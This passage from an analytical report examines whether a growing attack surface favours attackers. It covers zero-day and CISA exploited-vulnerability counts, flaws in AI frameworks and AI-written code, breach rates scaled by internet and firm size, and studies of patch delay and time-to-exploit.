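Two years of data are too few to distinguish a trend from yearly variation. Google has counted zero-days for longer, and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) lists 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. The yearly count has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021, above the level of earlier years. Disclosures grew steeply over the same period, but zero-days did not rise to match.

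This stability may have ended in the first eight months of 2026. At 11 a month, Google would have seen about 88 zero-days by the end of August, nearly as many as in all of 2025. The same pace would give 132 for the full year, well above the record of 100.

The targets changed while the total was stable. In 2025, 48% of zero-days were in products for businesses, the highest share so far, and the share in browsers fell below 10%. Charrier and colleagues take the fall in browser attacks as a sign that browser makers' security improvements are working, though they also think attackers have become better at hiding. They expect more software and devices to expand attack surfaces and make break-ins easier. This is close to the claim that growth favors attackers, though their own counts before 2026 give that claim only limited support.

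A zero-day count can rise because defenses have improved. Google counted 9 zero-days in mobile devices in 2024 and 15 in 2025, partly because several attacks in 2025 needed three or more flaws in a row to get past the devices' protections. An attack that now needs three flaws instead of one is harder to carry out, but it adds three to the count.

CISA keeps a separate list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which Gamblin put at 1,587 entries in May 2026. By November 27 it had added 324 flaws during the year, compared with 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). That is an increase of at least 45%. Entries for the network equipment maker Cisco rose from 7 to 22, accounting for 15 of the 100 additional flaws.

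CISA adds a flaw to its list when it has evidence of exploitation, whatever year the flaw became public, so a flaw disclosed in 2015 can be added in 2026. But Google's yearly totals cover only flaws that became public and came under attack in the same period. By both measures, exploitation grew substantially in 2026, but more slowly than disclosure.

### What exploitation counts leave out

Even a perfect count of exploited flaws would not measure the number of break-ins. Suppose a spy agency uses ten flaws against one ministry each, while a criminal gang uses a single flaw against 10,000 companies. The agency adds ten to the count and the gang adds one. If the gang then switches to a new flaw each month, the count rises by eleven over the next year, even if the number of victims stays the same. Cheaper exploits would make such switching more common.

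The count also doesn't measure the risk per system. Attackers used 67% more flaws a month in 2026 than in 2025, but the risk to an average system could have risen by more or less than that, depending on how many systems ran the affected products, how quickly their owners patched them and how many of them attackers targeted.

Detection is incomplete and is worst for some of the most attractive targets. Most edge devices can't run the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers. Google found 14 zero-days in such devices in 2025 and believes the real number was higher. It also revises past totals when it learns of old incidents.

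Flaws in cloud services are often missing from both kinds of count. A company that runs its software on its own servers can fix a flaw for every customer at once, and Google notes that such companies often do so for AI-found flaws without requesting a CVE. Customers may never hear of the flaw. As more software moves to the cloud, CVE totals will cover a smaller share of the software people use. Defenders can fix flaws fastest in this uncounted software, so the records probably make their position look worse than it is.

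### Flaws in AI software

AI also adds new software to attack. Google counted 2,076 flaws in AI-related software from January 2025 to August 2026, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026. The monthly average therefore rose roughly fourfold, from fewer than 50 in 2025 to about 190 in 2026, while all disclosures grew by 90%. AI software still accounted for only about 2.5% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

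About half of the year's AI-related flaws, 782, were in agent orchestration frameworks, which connect an AI model to tools and data so it can carry out multi-step tasks. These frameworks often have permission to run code or use other services, so a flaw in one can let an attacker do the same. Another 212 flaws were in programs that run AI models and answer requests to them. Nearly a quarter of those involved either an interface that required no login or a way to make the server send requests on an attacker's behalf.

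Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues report in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* that the security company Trend Micro found 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024. That is more than three times Google's figure for the same year. The companies must be defining AI software differently, and neither total means much without its definition. Trend Micro, like many of the firms that count these flaws, also sells protection against them.

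In *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, Costa analyzed all 1,352 security notices published from January to June 2026 for packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. The share that concerned AI tools rose from 16% in January to 34% in June. Of the notices about AI tools, 71% had a severity of high or critical, compared with 45% of the others. The AI packages open-webui and PraisonAI had the most notices, with 78 and 76.

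In the search models, this kind of growth should help attackers most, because it consists of distinct new programs that few people have examined. The exploitation data don't yet show that effect. Google had confirmed attacks on only a handful of the AI-related flaws disclosed in 2026 and had seen no zero-day attacks on AI infrastructure. Attackers may have found too few valuable victims that run these programs, in which case the break-even condition predicts more attacks as businesses adopt them. The surge in reports may also come partly from researchers turning to fashionable software.

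### Flaws in AI-written code

AI also adds to the attack surface when it writes ordinary software. CVE counts can't measure this contribution, because a CVE record describes a flaw and the affected product but usually doesn't indicate whether a person or an AI system wrote the faulty code. The company may not know either if its programmers edit what the AI produces.

The effect depends on the number of flaws per line and the amount of code, which could move in opposite directions. Suppose a company's programmers write 100,000 lines a year that contain 50 flaws. With AI, the company produces 300,000 lines with half as many flaws per line, or 75 flaws in all, so attackers have 50% more to look for. If the extra code went into new products, a customer who uses only the old product is exposed to fewer flaws, provided the products aren't connected. If it all went into one product, every customer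 is exposed to more.

A test that compares AI systems with human programmers on the same task measures only the first of these quantities. A company can also use some of the labor it saves to look for flaws in new code before release, which a comparison of unreviewed code would miss. In the example, finding and fixing a third of the 75 flaws would bring the total back to 50. Lohn's worry about uniform mistakes would still apply to the remaining flaws.

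## Breach rates relative to the size of networks and organizations

The number of flaws that attackers use is a poor measure of how often they break in. A more direct test of whether a growing attack surface favors attackers is to divide the number of break-ins by the number of users, systems or organizations and see whether the ratio rises. Both numbers are hard to measure. *Counting the costs* (2025), from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argues that policymakers still cannot tell whether security is getting better or worse.

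### How large the surface is

Nobody counts the attack surface of the whole internet, so researchers use substitute measures. In *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think* (2015), the political scientist Eric Jardine collected several for 2008 to 2014.

| Measure of size | 2008 | 2014 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered domains | 177 million | 288 million | 1.6-fold |
| Internet users | 1.56 billion | 2.93 billion | 1.9-fold |
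| Websites | 172 million | 969 million | 5.6-fold |
| Data traffic | 122 billion GB | 767 billion GB | 6.3-fold |

The choice of substitute matters because a crime that tripled over those six years rose relative to the number of users but fell relative to the number of websites. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimates that about 5.5 billion people were online in 2024 and six billion in 2025. The number of devices probably grows faster than the number of people online, because one person can own several. Scans that try every internet address and count the services that respond measure the attack surface more closely, but they miss employees' inboxes and the code libraries inside programs.

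A count of devices or users doesn't capture changes that shrink the attack surface or make it safer. When a hundred firms stop running their own mail servers and rent the service from one provider, there are far fewer servers to neglect, though a break-in at the provider could affect all of them. Software makers also remove old features. Microsoft dropped several aging technologies from Internet Explorer 7 partly to shrink its attack surface, as Tudor Dumitraș notes in *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces*. Automatic updates leave the entry points in place but close known flaws sooner, and memory-safe programming languages such as Rust prevent most errors in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't.

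### Cybercrime divided by the size of the internet

Jardine observed that security companies publish cybercrime figures as totals or yearly changes, while police statistics usually give crimes per head of population. He divided each of 13 indicators by one or more measures of the internet's size. He found that for six of them, the raw number got worse while the ratio improved. For another six, both improved, but the ratio improved faster. Only the cost of detecting breaches got worse by both measures.

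The ratio had to look better than the raw number in every case, because all his measures of size were growing and dividing any series by a growing number makes its trend look better. The important questions are whether each ratio fell and whether it measures anyone's risk.

Several of Jardine's ratios can improve without internet users becoming safer. Newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,562 in 2008 to 6,549 in 2014 but fell from 3.56 to 2.24 per million internet users. A flaw in a popular browser exposes everyone who uses that browser, so new users don't make the existing ones any safer. Jardine would have preferred to divide by the number of programs in use, which nobody knows. For the cost ratios, he divided the average cost of one breach by the internet's contribution to the economy, so the ratio could improve even if the number of breaches doubled.

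Two of his indicators come closer to measuring the risk per user, and they moved in opposite directions. The number of computers that criminals had infected and could control remotely fell from 9.4 million to 1.9 million, or from about 6,000 to 650 per million users. But web-based attacks recorded by the security company Kaspersky rose from 24 million to 1.4 billion, or from about 15,000 to 490,000 per million users, a 32-fold rise per user. Relative to websites or traffic, attacks rose about tenfold. Jardine acknowledged the increase but listed this indicator among the improving ones because the ratios had fallen since 2012.

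Infected computers are better evidence, because each one is a successful break-in, while a recorded attack may have failed. Kaspersky's total also depends on how many machines report to it. A later paper, *Mind the denominator* (Jardine, 2018), proposes dividing by the density of such sensors or the number of security staff instead of the size of the internet. Jardine concedes that normalising a bad measure does not make it a good one.

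The technology news site The Register, in *Cyber-security's dirty little secret* (2015), put the word "research" in scare quotes and pointed to Jardine's "relatively poor data". Dan Geer (2015), who co-wrote the warning about Microsoft's monoculture, agreed that counts need a denominator but had a more basic objection. He thought cyber risk was heavy-tailed, meaning that a few events are far larger than the typical one, so an average over quiet years is a poor guide to the worst case. As systems come to depend on one another, he argued, "most days will be better and better but some will be worse than ever".

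Geer's example was Nimda, a virus that spread in September 2001 and left a back door in the computers it infected. An older virus, still available online, made computers dial the US emergency number repeatedly. Geer thinks that anyone who had combined the two could have shut down emergency phone lines across the country. Nobody did, so breach rates don't reflect the danger. A falling rate is therefore not proof of safety, but his example isn't evidence that risk is rising, and no number of years without such an attack could count against his argument.

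Payment fraud has an unusually good denominator, the total value of payments. Ross Anderson and his colleagues estimated the costs of cybercrime in 2012 and again in 2019, in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*. The 2019 paper concluded that about half of all property crime now happened online. Between the two studies, payment fraud more than doubled in value but fell slightly as a share of payments. Growth therefore favored the criminals by total losses, but not by losses per dollar spent.

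### Data breaches over time

*Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) examined whether data breaches in the United States were getting larger or more frequent. The data came from a public list that the nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse had kept since 2005. The paper analyzed the 2,253 breaches for which the list gave the number of exposed records. Nearly two thirds came from negligence, such as a lost laptop, and most of the rest from malicious acts such as hacking.

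The researchers fitted models that allowed the typical size and daily number of breaches to change over time, and penalized added complexity. For both negligent and malicious breaches, the best model had no trend in either. Throughout the decade, the median negligent breach exposed 383 records and the median malicious breach exposed 3,141. Breaches of at least 500,000 records showed no trend either.

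They attributed the alarming headlines of the time to heavy tails. The security company Symantec had reported 62% more breaches in 2013 than in 2012. When they simulated breaches at a constant underlying rate, increases that large appeared in 14% of year-to-year comparisons. The total number of exposed records varied even more, because a single huge breach can account for most of a year's total.

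Edwards and colleagues found that the total number of breaches stayed flat over a decade in which the number of connected systems grew. This implies a falling rate per system, though they did not calculate one. The flat total is more surprising because new disclosure laws, which 48 of the 50 states had by January 2015, should have raised the number of reported breaches. The researchers suggest that defenders and attackers may have improved at about the same pace, which biologists call the Red Queen effect. That would explain a constant rate per system, but not a constant total as the number of systems grew. For the total to stay constant, defenders would have had to improve somewhat faster, or attackers would have had to be too few to use the new opportunities.

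Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from overlapping data. They combined two databases to study 619 breaches worldwide, from 2007 to April 2015, that each exposed more than 50,000 items of personal information. The frequency was stable in the United States and rising elsewhere. They estimate by regression that the worldwide rate rose from about 5.4 to 6.9 such breaches a month over the period. They call this growth practically insignificant, which seems too dismissive for a rise of about a quarter, though the rise could be due to chance.

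Wheatley and colleagues disagree with Edwards and colleagues mainly about the size of breaches. Wheatley and colleagues found that the largest breaches were getting larger, and they estimated that the largest possible breach was about 200 million items and would grow by half over the next five years. The results may differ because Edwards and colleagues let the typical size of a breach drift over time but held the spread around it constant, so their models could miss a change confined to the extreme cases. Wheatley and colleagues looked only at large breaches and tested for that change. If both are right, an organization's risk of a breach did not rise, but the worst breaches exposed more people.

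Both studies end in 2015. The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), by the research firm Cyentia Institute with funding from CISA, counts publicly known security incidents of all kinds from 2008 to 2024. The count rose from about 450 a quarter to about 3,000, with a plateau from 2013 until around 2019, when ransomware spread. The number of internet users grew about 3.5-fold over the full period, so incidents per user roughly doubled.

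Cyentia also estimates that a typical firm's chance of having at least one incident in a year rose from 2.5% to 9.3%. This is probably the best long-run evidence that risk per organization has gone up, but two features of the data weaken it.

Nobody knows how many organizations exist worldwide, so Cyentia estimates a firm's yearly chance of an incident using only the firms in its incident database. This leaves out every firm that has never had a known incident. Suppose a country has 10,000 firms, of which 500 have ever reported an incident and 50 report one this year. Cyentia's method gives a 10% chance, but the chance across all firms is 0.5%. The method can also distort the trend. If a firm that first appears in the database in 2021 counts as an incident-free firm in 2008, the early figures come out too low.

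The other is reporting. Edwards and colleagues cite informal surveys of security professionals in which between 60% and 89% of incidents went unreported. If the reported share had grown from 11% to 40%, the number of known incidents would have risen 3.6-fold with no change in the real number, which almost exactly matches the rise in Cyentia's probability. There is no evidence that reporting improved by that much, but it did change. Cyentia attributes part of the early climb to new disclosure laws, and thinks such laws also explain why its records contain more and more small losses from accidental disclosures. Recent counts can also be too low because many incidents become public long after they happen. Cyentia's records showed a drop in the last quarter of 2024 that disappeared when it added incidents from a news-monitoring service.

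Losses per incident have grown more than the number of incidents. The median loss in Cyentia's trend analysis rose from $190,000 to $2.9 million, adjusted for inflation, and from 0.08% to 0.65% of the victim's annual revenue. But most incidents have no published loss, and the result depends heavily on who collects the figures. For 2024, the median was $950,000 in Cyentia's main database and $28.5 million in the news-monitoring data, since journalists mostly cover severe incidents. The median ransomware loss grew about 20-fold, while losses from the costliest 10% of other intrusions fell sharply.

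### Large and small organizations

Another way to test the claim is to compare organizations of different sizes over the same period. A company with ten times the revenue probably has more servers, employees and suppliers, so it should have more break-ins. If each entry point carries the same risk, it should have about ten times as many break-ins.

The table uses Cyentia Institute figures. The middle columns compare each group's incidents with its number of firms, and are useful only for comparing rows and years. The last column gives the chance of at least one incident in a year relative to the median organization, and covers only firms already in the database.

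| Yearly revenue | Incidents relative to firms, 2009 | Incidents relative to firms, 2024 | Relative chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| $10–100 million | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| $100 million–1 billion | 17 | 7.2 | 0.80 |
| $1–10 billion | 110 | 32 | 1.20 |
| $10–100 billion | 530 | 77 | 2.49 |
| Over $100 billion | 3,600 | 620 | 3.46 |

In 2024, each tenfold rise in revenue, or one step up the table, multiplied incidents per firm by about four on average. Larger firms therefore had more incidents each but fewer per dollar of revenue. Using different data, Wheatley and colleagues similarly found that breach frequency grew as the 0.6 power of a company's market value, so a tenfold rise in value also meant about four times as many breaches.

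The simplest explanation is that big companies protect each system better. Alternatively, the number of systems may grow more slowly than revenue, in which case the risk per system could be the same at every size. The real relationship between company size and breaches is probably even weaker than the reported one, because a break-in at a famous company is hard to hide and one at a small firm may never become public.

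The last column shows a much smaller gap, partly because it omits the many small firms that have never reported an incident and counts a firm with ten incidents in a year the same as a firm with one. Cyentia's earlier work found that risk rose more steeply among the largest firms. It put the yearly chance of a breach at about 50% for the 250 largest US firms and 2% for small and mid-sized ones, according to Claims Journal (2020). Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insight Study 20/20* also found that just over 60% of the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies, had at least one incident in a decade. If nearly all of the top 250 were among them, the other 750 had a yearly chance of only about 6%.

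More severe breaches can offset the advantage of size. Wheatley and colleagues found that the severity of a breach also grows as s^0.6. If frequency and severity multiply, the expected number of records lost grows as s^1.2, so a company ten times as large loses about 16 times as many. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008) reported an even stronger effect, in which the losses from a single event grow faster than the number of employees. It suggests that large organizations may hold disproportionately more personal data, attract more attackers and have more outside connections, and that an intruder can steal many records with little more effort than a few. Edwards and colleagues, however, found no significant link between the size of a US university and the size of its breaches.

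Insurance claims show a similar pattern in financial losses. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024, and 98% of them came from companies with less than $2 billion in revenue. Only 0.7% of these smaller companies' claims reached $5 million, compared with 24% of the larger companies' claims. The study can't show which group is more likely to make a claim, because that requires the number of insured firms in each group. Smaller companies lose more relative to their revenue. In the 2020 Cyentia figures, a typical incident cost the largest companies a negligible share of revenue, while a business with less than $100,000 in revenue could expect to lose a quarter of a year's earnings.

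The change over time is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the claim. In Cyentia's figures, the yearly chance of an incident more than doubled for firms with less than $100 million in revenue. For firms above $100 billion it fell, by a third in one passage of the study and by half in another, even though these firms have presumably added the most systems. Cyentia only guesses at the cause. Criminals may have moved toward easier targets, and small firms may have gone online faster than they could defend their growing attack surfaces, while large firms could afford to keep up. Both guesses fit the argument that attackers with cheaper labor will turn to smaller victims, though most of this change came before capable AI agents.

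Size alone doesn't determine how well a firm is prepared. The US Office of Financial Research's *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025) compared security scores from an insurance analytics company and found that mid-sized financial firms scored lower than both small and large ones. All these comparisons are between different firms in the same year. A firm that doubles in size in a year may not have time to build the defenses of a firm that has been that large for decades.

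### The part of the surface that attackers use

New flaws and entry points add risk only where somebody attacks them, so Nayak, Marino, Efstathopoulos and Dumitraș tried to measure the attacked part of the attack surface directly. They combined the US database of known flaws with records from Symantec security software, which ran on more than six million computers according to CPS-VO's *Empirical Models for Vulnerability Exploits* (2014), a progress report on the project. They studied Windows, Microsoft Office, Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader.

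They defined the exploitation ratio as the share of a product's disclosed flaws that attackers had used in real attacks. Dumitraș gives it as 15% overall, with no product above 35%. Google's figure for flaws disclosed in 2026 is far lower, at 0.23%, partly because it covers every product with a CVE record, while these four were among the world's most popular targets. Attackers had also had years to use the older flaws.

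Their second measure is the exercised attack surface, the number of different flaws that attackers try to use on one computer in a given month. It can shrink while the computer's full attack surface grows. The researchers also estimated the chance that a newly installed product would go a given number of months without an attack. Internet Explorer 7 and Adobe Reader 10 did notably better than the versions before them on both this estimate and the exploitation ratio. Both releases introduced a sandbox, which confines malicious code so it can't reach the rest of the system. Because several protections were often introduced together, the researchers could not credit the improvement to any one of them.

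Even among the flaws that attackers use, most attacks target a small share. Allodi (2015), in *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation?*, examined 75.7 million attacks on 374 flaws between 2009 and 2012, also from Symantec's records. Less than 10% of the flaws generally accounted for more than 90% of the attacks. A thousand new flaws would therefore have changed an ordinary user's risk very little unless one of them became heavily attacked. The records include failed attacks and omit any that Symantec's software did not recognize, which would include many attacks using undisclosed flaws.

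More recent data suggest that attackers are using more of the exposed surface. Among Cyentia's incidents with a known method of entry, the share involving a flaw in a public-facing application rose from 5% in 2016 to 34% in 2024. Cyentia thinks this probably reflects the growth of companies' attack surfaces, and the rise is the most direct support for that link in the breach data. But the most common method throughout was logging in to a valid account, often with a stolen password. Attackers used it in 43% to 60% of incidents, and it depends more on people and logins than on the amount of software.

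### Healey's systemwide advantage

Attackers can have a large advantage across the internet as a whole even when the risk to each user is low. Jason Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, argues that attackers have had such an advantage for decades. He thinks analysts disagree partly because they study different contests. Some may look at a single computer, some at one attacker against one defender, as Slayton did with Stuxnet, and others at military hackers fighting over networks or at rivalries between states. Healey is most interested in the contest between all attackers and all defenders, in which one attack can reach many victims.

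Healey gives several causes for the attackers' advantage. The internet's designers put availability ahead of security, and later networks inherited the weaknesses. Widely shared software lets one flaw expose millions of machines. The internet is too complex for anybody to know its full state. When a serious flaw was found in 2021 in log4j, a component buried inside many other programs, defenders had to search hundreds of millions of devices for it. He notes that most of the reasons experts gave for the attackers' advantage in 1991 still applied thirty years later.

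These causes explain how a single attack can spread so far, but they don't show how often attacks succeed or what they cost. Healey recognizes this gap and proposes indicators, which he thinks need only show the direction of change. His evidence for them is mixed.

One indicator of whether attackers are gaining an advantage is the scale they achieve for a given investment. Finding more zero-days in use, and finding that they last longer, would suggest that this scale is rising. Google's counts of zero-days in use were fairly steady from 2021 to 2025 and rose in 2026, though better detection would also raise the counts. Defenders have become more resilient. The internet once relied on two main exchange points, where networks connect to one another, but by 2021 it had more than 1,100, which makes it much harder for an attack to disrupt the whole network.

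Healey also proposes tracking the profits of cybercrime. He cites an estimate that some common criminal businesses cost nearly $3,800 a month to run and can bring in up to $1 million. Comparing these figures comes close to measuring the return on effort, but the $1 million is a maximum, and an average that included failed operations would be more useful.

Healey would then compare how easily intruders hide with how quickly defenders find them. In 2016, nearly 70% of breaches took months or longer to detect, and about 25% took days or less. By 2020 the proportions had reversed. He doubts that defenders deserve the credit, because ransomware gangs announce themselves to get paid. Criminal groups had also become much faster at moving from the first machine they entered to the rest of a company's network.

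Counting victims is difficult even for a single campaign. In the SolarWinds operation, which Russian intelligence conducted through a software supplier, 18,000 companies received the compromised software, but the intruders entered only about 110 organizations. The breach rate is more than 160 times higher if an analyst uses the first number instead of the second. One intrusion gave the attackers a possible way into thousands of companies, which is why Healey emphasizes attacks of this kind.

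Growth can give defenders the same leverage. Healey mainly recommends investing in measures that protect many systems at once, such as Windows Update, which delivers each fix to every machine that accepts it. His last indicator compares how hard it is to patch a vulnerability with how hard it is to exploit it. Researchers he quotes found that attackers have the advantage until a patch comes out, defenders gain it as the first owners install the patch, and attackers regain it as the remaining owners fall behind.

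## Studies of patch delay

Researchers can measure Healey's last indicator by comparing patch lag with time-to-exploit, both in days. Growth could favor attackers even without adding flaws, if owners took longer to patch each system as they acquired more of them.

### How researchers measure patch lag

Researchers measure how fast owners patch servers by scanning the internet. They use a program to contact each address and judge from the reply whether the software there still has the flaw. Scans miss software that doesn't answer outsiders, such as browsers and document readers. For those, researchers use records from security software on users' machines, which show every installed program but cover only the security company's customers. Software makers can also count the machines that request updates, but this misses machines whose owners have turned automatic updates off, as many companies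 do.

Surveys include businesses that no scanner covers, but their answers are harder to interpret. The UK survey that Murphy and Stone cite asked about policies on security updates, so it shows what businesses intend to do rather than when they install patches. All these methods also measure delay only from when a patch exists, so they omit the time a vulnerability report waits in a maintainer's backlog.

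Estimates of patch delay can vary greatly with the method used. One study of visits to Google's servers concluded that 97% of the copies of Chrome in active use had moved to a new version within 21 days. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) used records from the machines and found that Chrome patches typically took 246 days to reach 90% of vulnerable computers. Those records included copies that people had installed but hardly ever opened. Version numbers can also mislead. InfoQ's *The Attacker Defender Divide* describes a public package of the programming language Java that in 2019 had an up-to-date version number but lacked the matching patches, so scanners would have reported no known flaws in it.

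Researchers rarely report an average patch lag, because some owners haven't patched when a study ends and others never will. They report a survival curve, which gives the share of vulnerable systems still open after each number of days, and often a half-life, the time in which owners patch half of the systems. Nobody has to wait for the slowest owners to calculate a half-life. If owners patch at a constant rate with a half-life of h days, the share still open after t days is

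S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Half of the systems remain open after one half-life, a quarter after two and an eighth after three.

Nappa and colleagues summarize two early estimates of patch delay. Rescorla studied a 2002 flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and measured a patching rate of 0.11 a day, which gives a half-life of 6.3 days. Most of the patching came in two waves, one after the disclosure and another after the release of a worm that used the flaw, and almost none came after a month. A later analysis of 30 million scans by the security company Qualys found a half-life of 20 to 30 days.

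Patching slows over time, so a constant rate is only an approximation. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* gives a 2025 survival curve for flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. About 85% of vulnerable systems were open when CISA listed the flaw, 63% a week later, 33% after three weeks and 12% after 90 days. The implied half-life is about 15 days for the first three weeks and 47 days after that. Qualys sells tools that automate patching, and its report argues for them, but Nappa and colleagues found the same slowdown. In their study, half of the vulnerable machines had a typical Chrome patch within 15 days. At a constant rate, 90% would have had it after 50 days, but it took five times as long.

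### Browsers, document readers and servers

Nappa and colleagues studied 8.4 million Windows machines that ran Symantec security software. They followed 1,593 flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2012, in ten popular programs. For each flaw, they identified the vulnerable versions and then looked for the first patched version to appear on each machine. They used survival analysis, a method from medical research that can include data from machines that left the study early.

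The software makers were fairly prompt, and patched versions began to appear on machines within a week of disclosure for 77% of the flaws. Users were slower. The typical time to patch half of the vulnerable machines was 15 days for Chrome, 36 for Firefox, 79 for Word, 188 for Adobe Reader and 247 for Flash Player. For the network tool Wireshark, no patch had reached half of the machines by the end of 2012, even for flaws from 2008. Only 37% of patches reached 90% of vulnerable machines during the study.

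To compare patching with the arrival of exploits, the researchers found the date of the earliest recorded exploit for 54 of the flaws. On that date, a median of 86% of vulnerable machines were still unpatched. Attackers may have had the exploit earlier, when even more machines were unpatched. Most of the dates came from a public database of exploit code, so they show when code was published rather than when attacks began. For 13 of the flaws, the date came from Symantec's records of real attacks, and in 12 of those cases more than half of the vulnerable machines were still unpatched. Antivirus software or other protections may have stopped some of the attacks.

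Programs often contain copies of the same component, and patching one copy does not fix the others. Half of the machines that Nappa and colleagues studied had Flash installed twice, once in the browser and once inside another Adobe product. Of the flaws they examined, 80 were in code that two programs shared. The two programs' patches for the same flaw came out a median of 11 days apart and up to 118 days apart, and on the same day in only seven cases. Attackers can use the earlier patch to learn what to look for in the program that is still unpatched. The researchers also demonstrated that an attacker could reach a forgotten old copy on a computer even when the main copy was up to date.

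Adding programs therefore makes patching more work even when it adds no new code. According to one study the researchers cite, a typical Windows user had to deal with 14 separate update mechanisms. Automatic updating reduced the median time to patch half of the machines from 41 days to 27. Machines that seemed, from the tools on them, to belong to security analysts took 18 days, compared with 45 for all users, though the study included only 369 such machines.

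Many servers also stay unpatched for months, even when the flaw is famous. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 affected 1.4 million servers, and Nappa and colleagues cite scans in which more than half of them were still vulnerable three months later. They also cite daily scans of more than 50,000 web servers after the discovery of a 2008 mistake in Debian's version of OpenSSL. Six months after the disclosure, 30% of the affected servers were still vulnerable. Fixing the mistake meant replacing each server's security certificate, and many owners apparently waited for the old one to expire.

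Windows Update is a strong counterexample to long patch delays. A study of 300 million of its users found that 80% received a patch within 24 hours of release. About 90% were fully up to date, compared with fewer than 5% before Microsoft turned on automatic updates by default. When the vendor controls updates, patching a million more copies takes little extra work.

### Does repair capacity grow with the number of systems?

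An organization's repair capacity is how much it can fix in a given period. Adding systems doesn't lengthen the wait for repairs if capacity grows in proportion, but each added system makes the others wait longer if capacity grows more slowly.

One of a series of patching studies by Cyentia and the security company Kenna compared attackers and defenders on about 18,000 flaws disclosed in 2019. According to InfoQ, attackers had the advantage in nine of the 15 months studied. Attackers led mainly because they started earlier. They had begun using about a quarter of the exploited flaws before disclosure, and defenders then took a month or more to install patches. Yet defenders needed about five months to patch 80% of their systems, while attackers needed about six to reach 80% of their targets.

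Differences between products can be much larger than that gap. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* covers 13 million machines at nearly 500 organizations. The organizations fixed half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products within 22 days, but took more than 900 days to fix half of those in SAP and Linux software. Attackers used flaws at nearly the same rate across vendors. Two organizations with the same number of systems can therefore differ 40-fold in how long their flaws stay open, depending on what software they run.

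Recent data suggest that the number of different flaws strains repair capacity more than the number of machines does. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. The median number of listed flaws to patch rose from 11 to 16 across more than 13,000 organizations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*.

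These figures may reflect a fixed capacity for patching. Applying the overall rates to the median organization gives about four listed flaws completely fixed a year, whether it had 11 to deal with (38% fixed) or 16 (26% fixed). This is only suggestive, because the overall rates may not hold for the median organization.

Verizon also found that 31% of the breaches it studied began with an exploited flaw, up from 20%, and that flaws outranked stolen credentials for the first time. Slower patching could explain the increase, but so could more attacks on flaws.

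Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records, each for one flaw on one machine. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes them as evidence that manual patching has reached its limit. The number of flaw-and-machine pairs rose from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025, and the number still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw rose from 31 million to 184 million. Verizon's researchers suggested that the data may show a "speed of light," or maximum speed, for patching that depends on people.

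The same numbers support a milder conclusion, that repair capacity was not fixed but failed to keep up with the workload in 2025. The share still open after 28 days fell from 45% in 2022 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 35% in 2025. Over the full period, owners' repairs within 28 days grew ninefold, slightly faster than the workload. In the last year, repairs grew by about 59% while the workload grew by 78%. The early response has worsened since 2022, with the share still open after one week rising from 56% to 63%.

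Part of the growth came from Qualys covering more organizations, so the figures don't measure how one organization's capacity changed as it grew. They also don't compare large organizations with small ones, but they are consistent with Verizon's figures. A central tool can install one patch on a thousand machines almost as easily as on ten, but a flaw in a different product usually needs its own testing, approval and downtime. On this evidence, adding copies of the same software slows repair less than adding different software.

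### Time-to-exploit falls below zero

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has for several years estimated the average time-to-exploit, counted from the release of the patch. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* reports a mean of 63 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 and 2019, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives minus one day for 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's summary of its latest yearly report, estimates minus seven days for 2025. A negative mean indicates that, on average, attacks begin before the patch is released.

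The mean time-to-exploit covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, of which there were 138 in 2023. Most new flaws are never exploited, so they have no time-to-exploit.

The mean also combines zero-days, which lower it, with n-days, which raise it. Suppose attackers use ten flaws in a year, seven of them 20 days before the patch and three 30 days after it. The mean is minus five days. If attackers learned to use the last three on the day the patch came out, the mean would fall only to minus 14. If better detection instead revealed five more zero-days like the first seven, the mean would fall to minus ten, with no change in what attackers did.

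Some of the historical fall came from a shift toward zero-days. Their share of exploited flaws rose from 62% in 2021 and 2022 to 70% in 2023, according to Information Security Buzz. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* says that improved detection might explain part of that rise, and that attackers were also using n-days sooner. They were most likely to start exploiting a flaw within a month of the patch and nearly always did so within six months. The dates are uncertain because, as CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes, victims often don't disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter.

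A different measure from the security company Rapid7 also declined but remains positive. The median time for a flaw to reach CISA's list fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. These figures include the time CISA took to learn of an attack.

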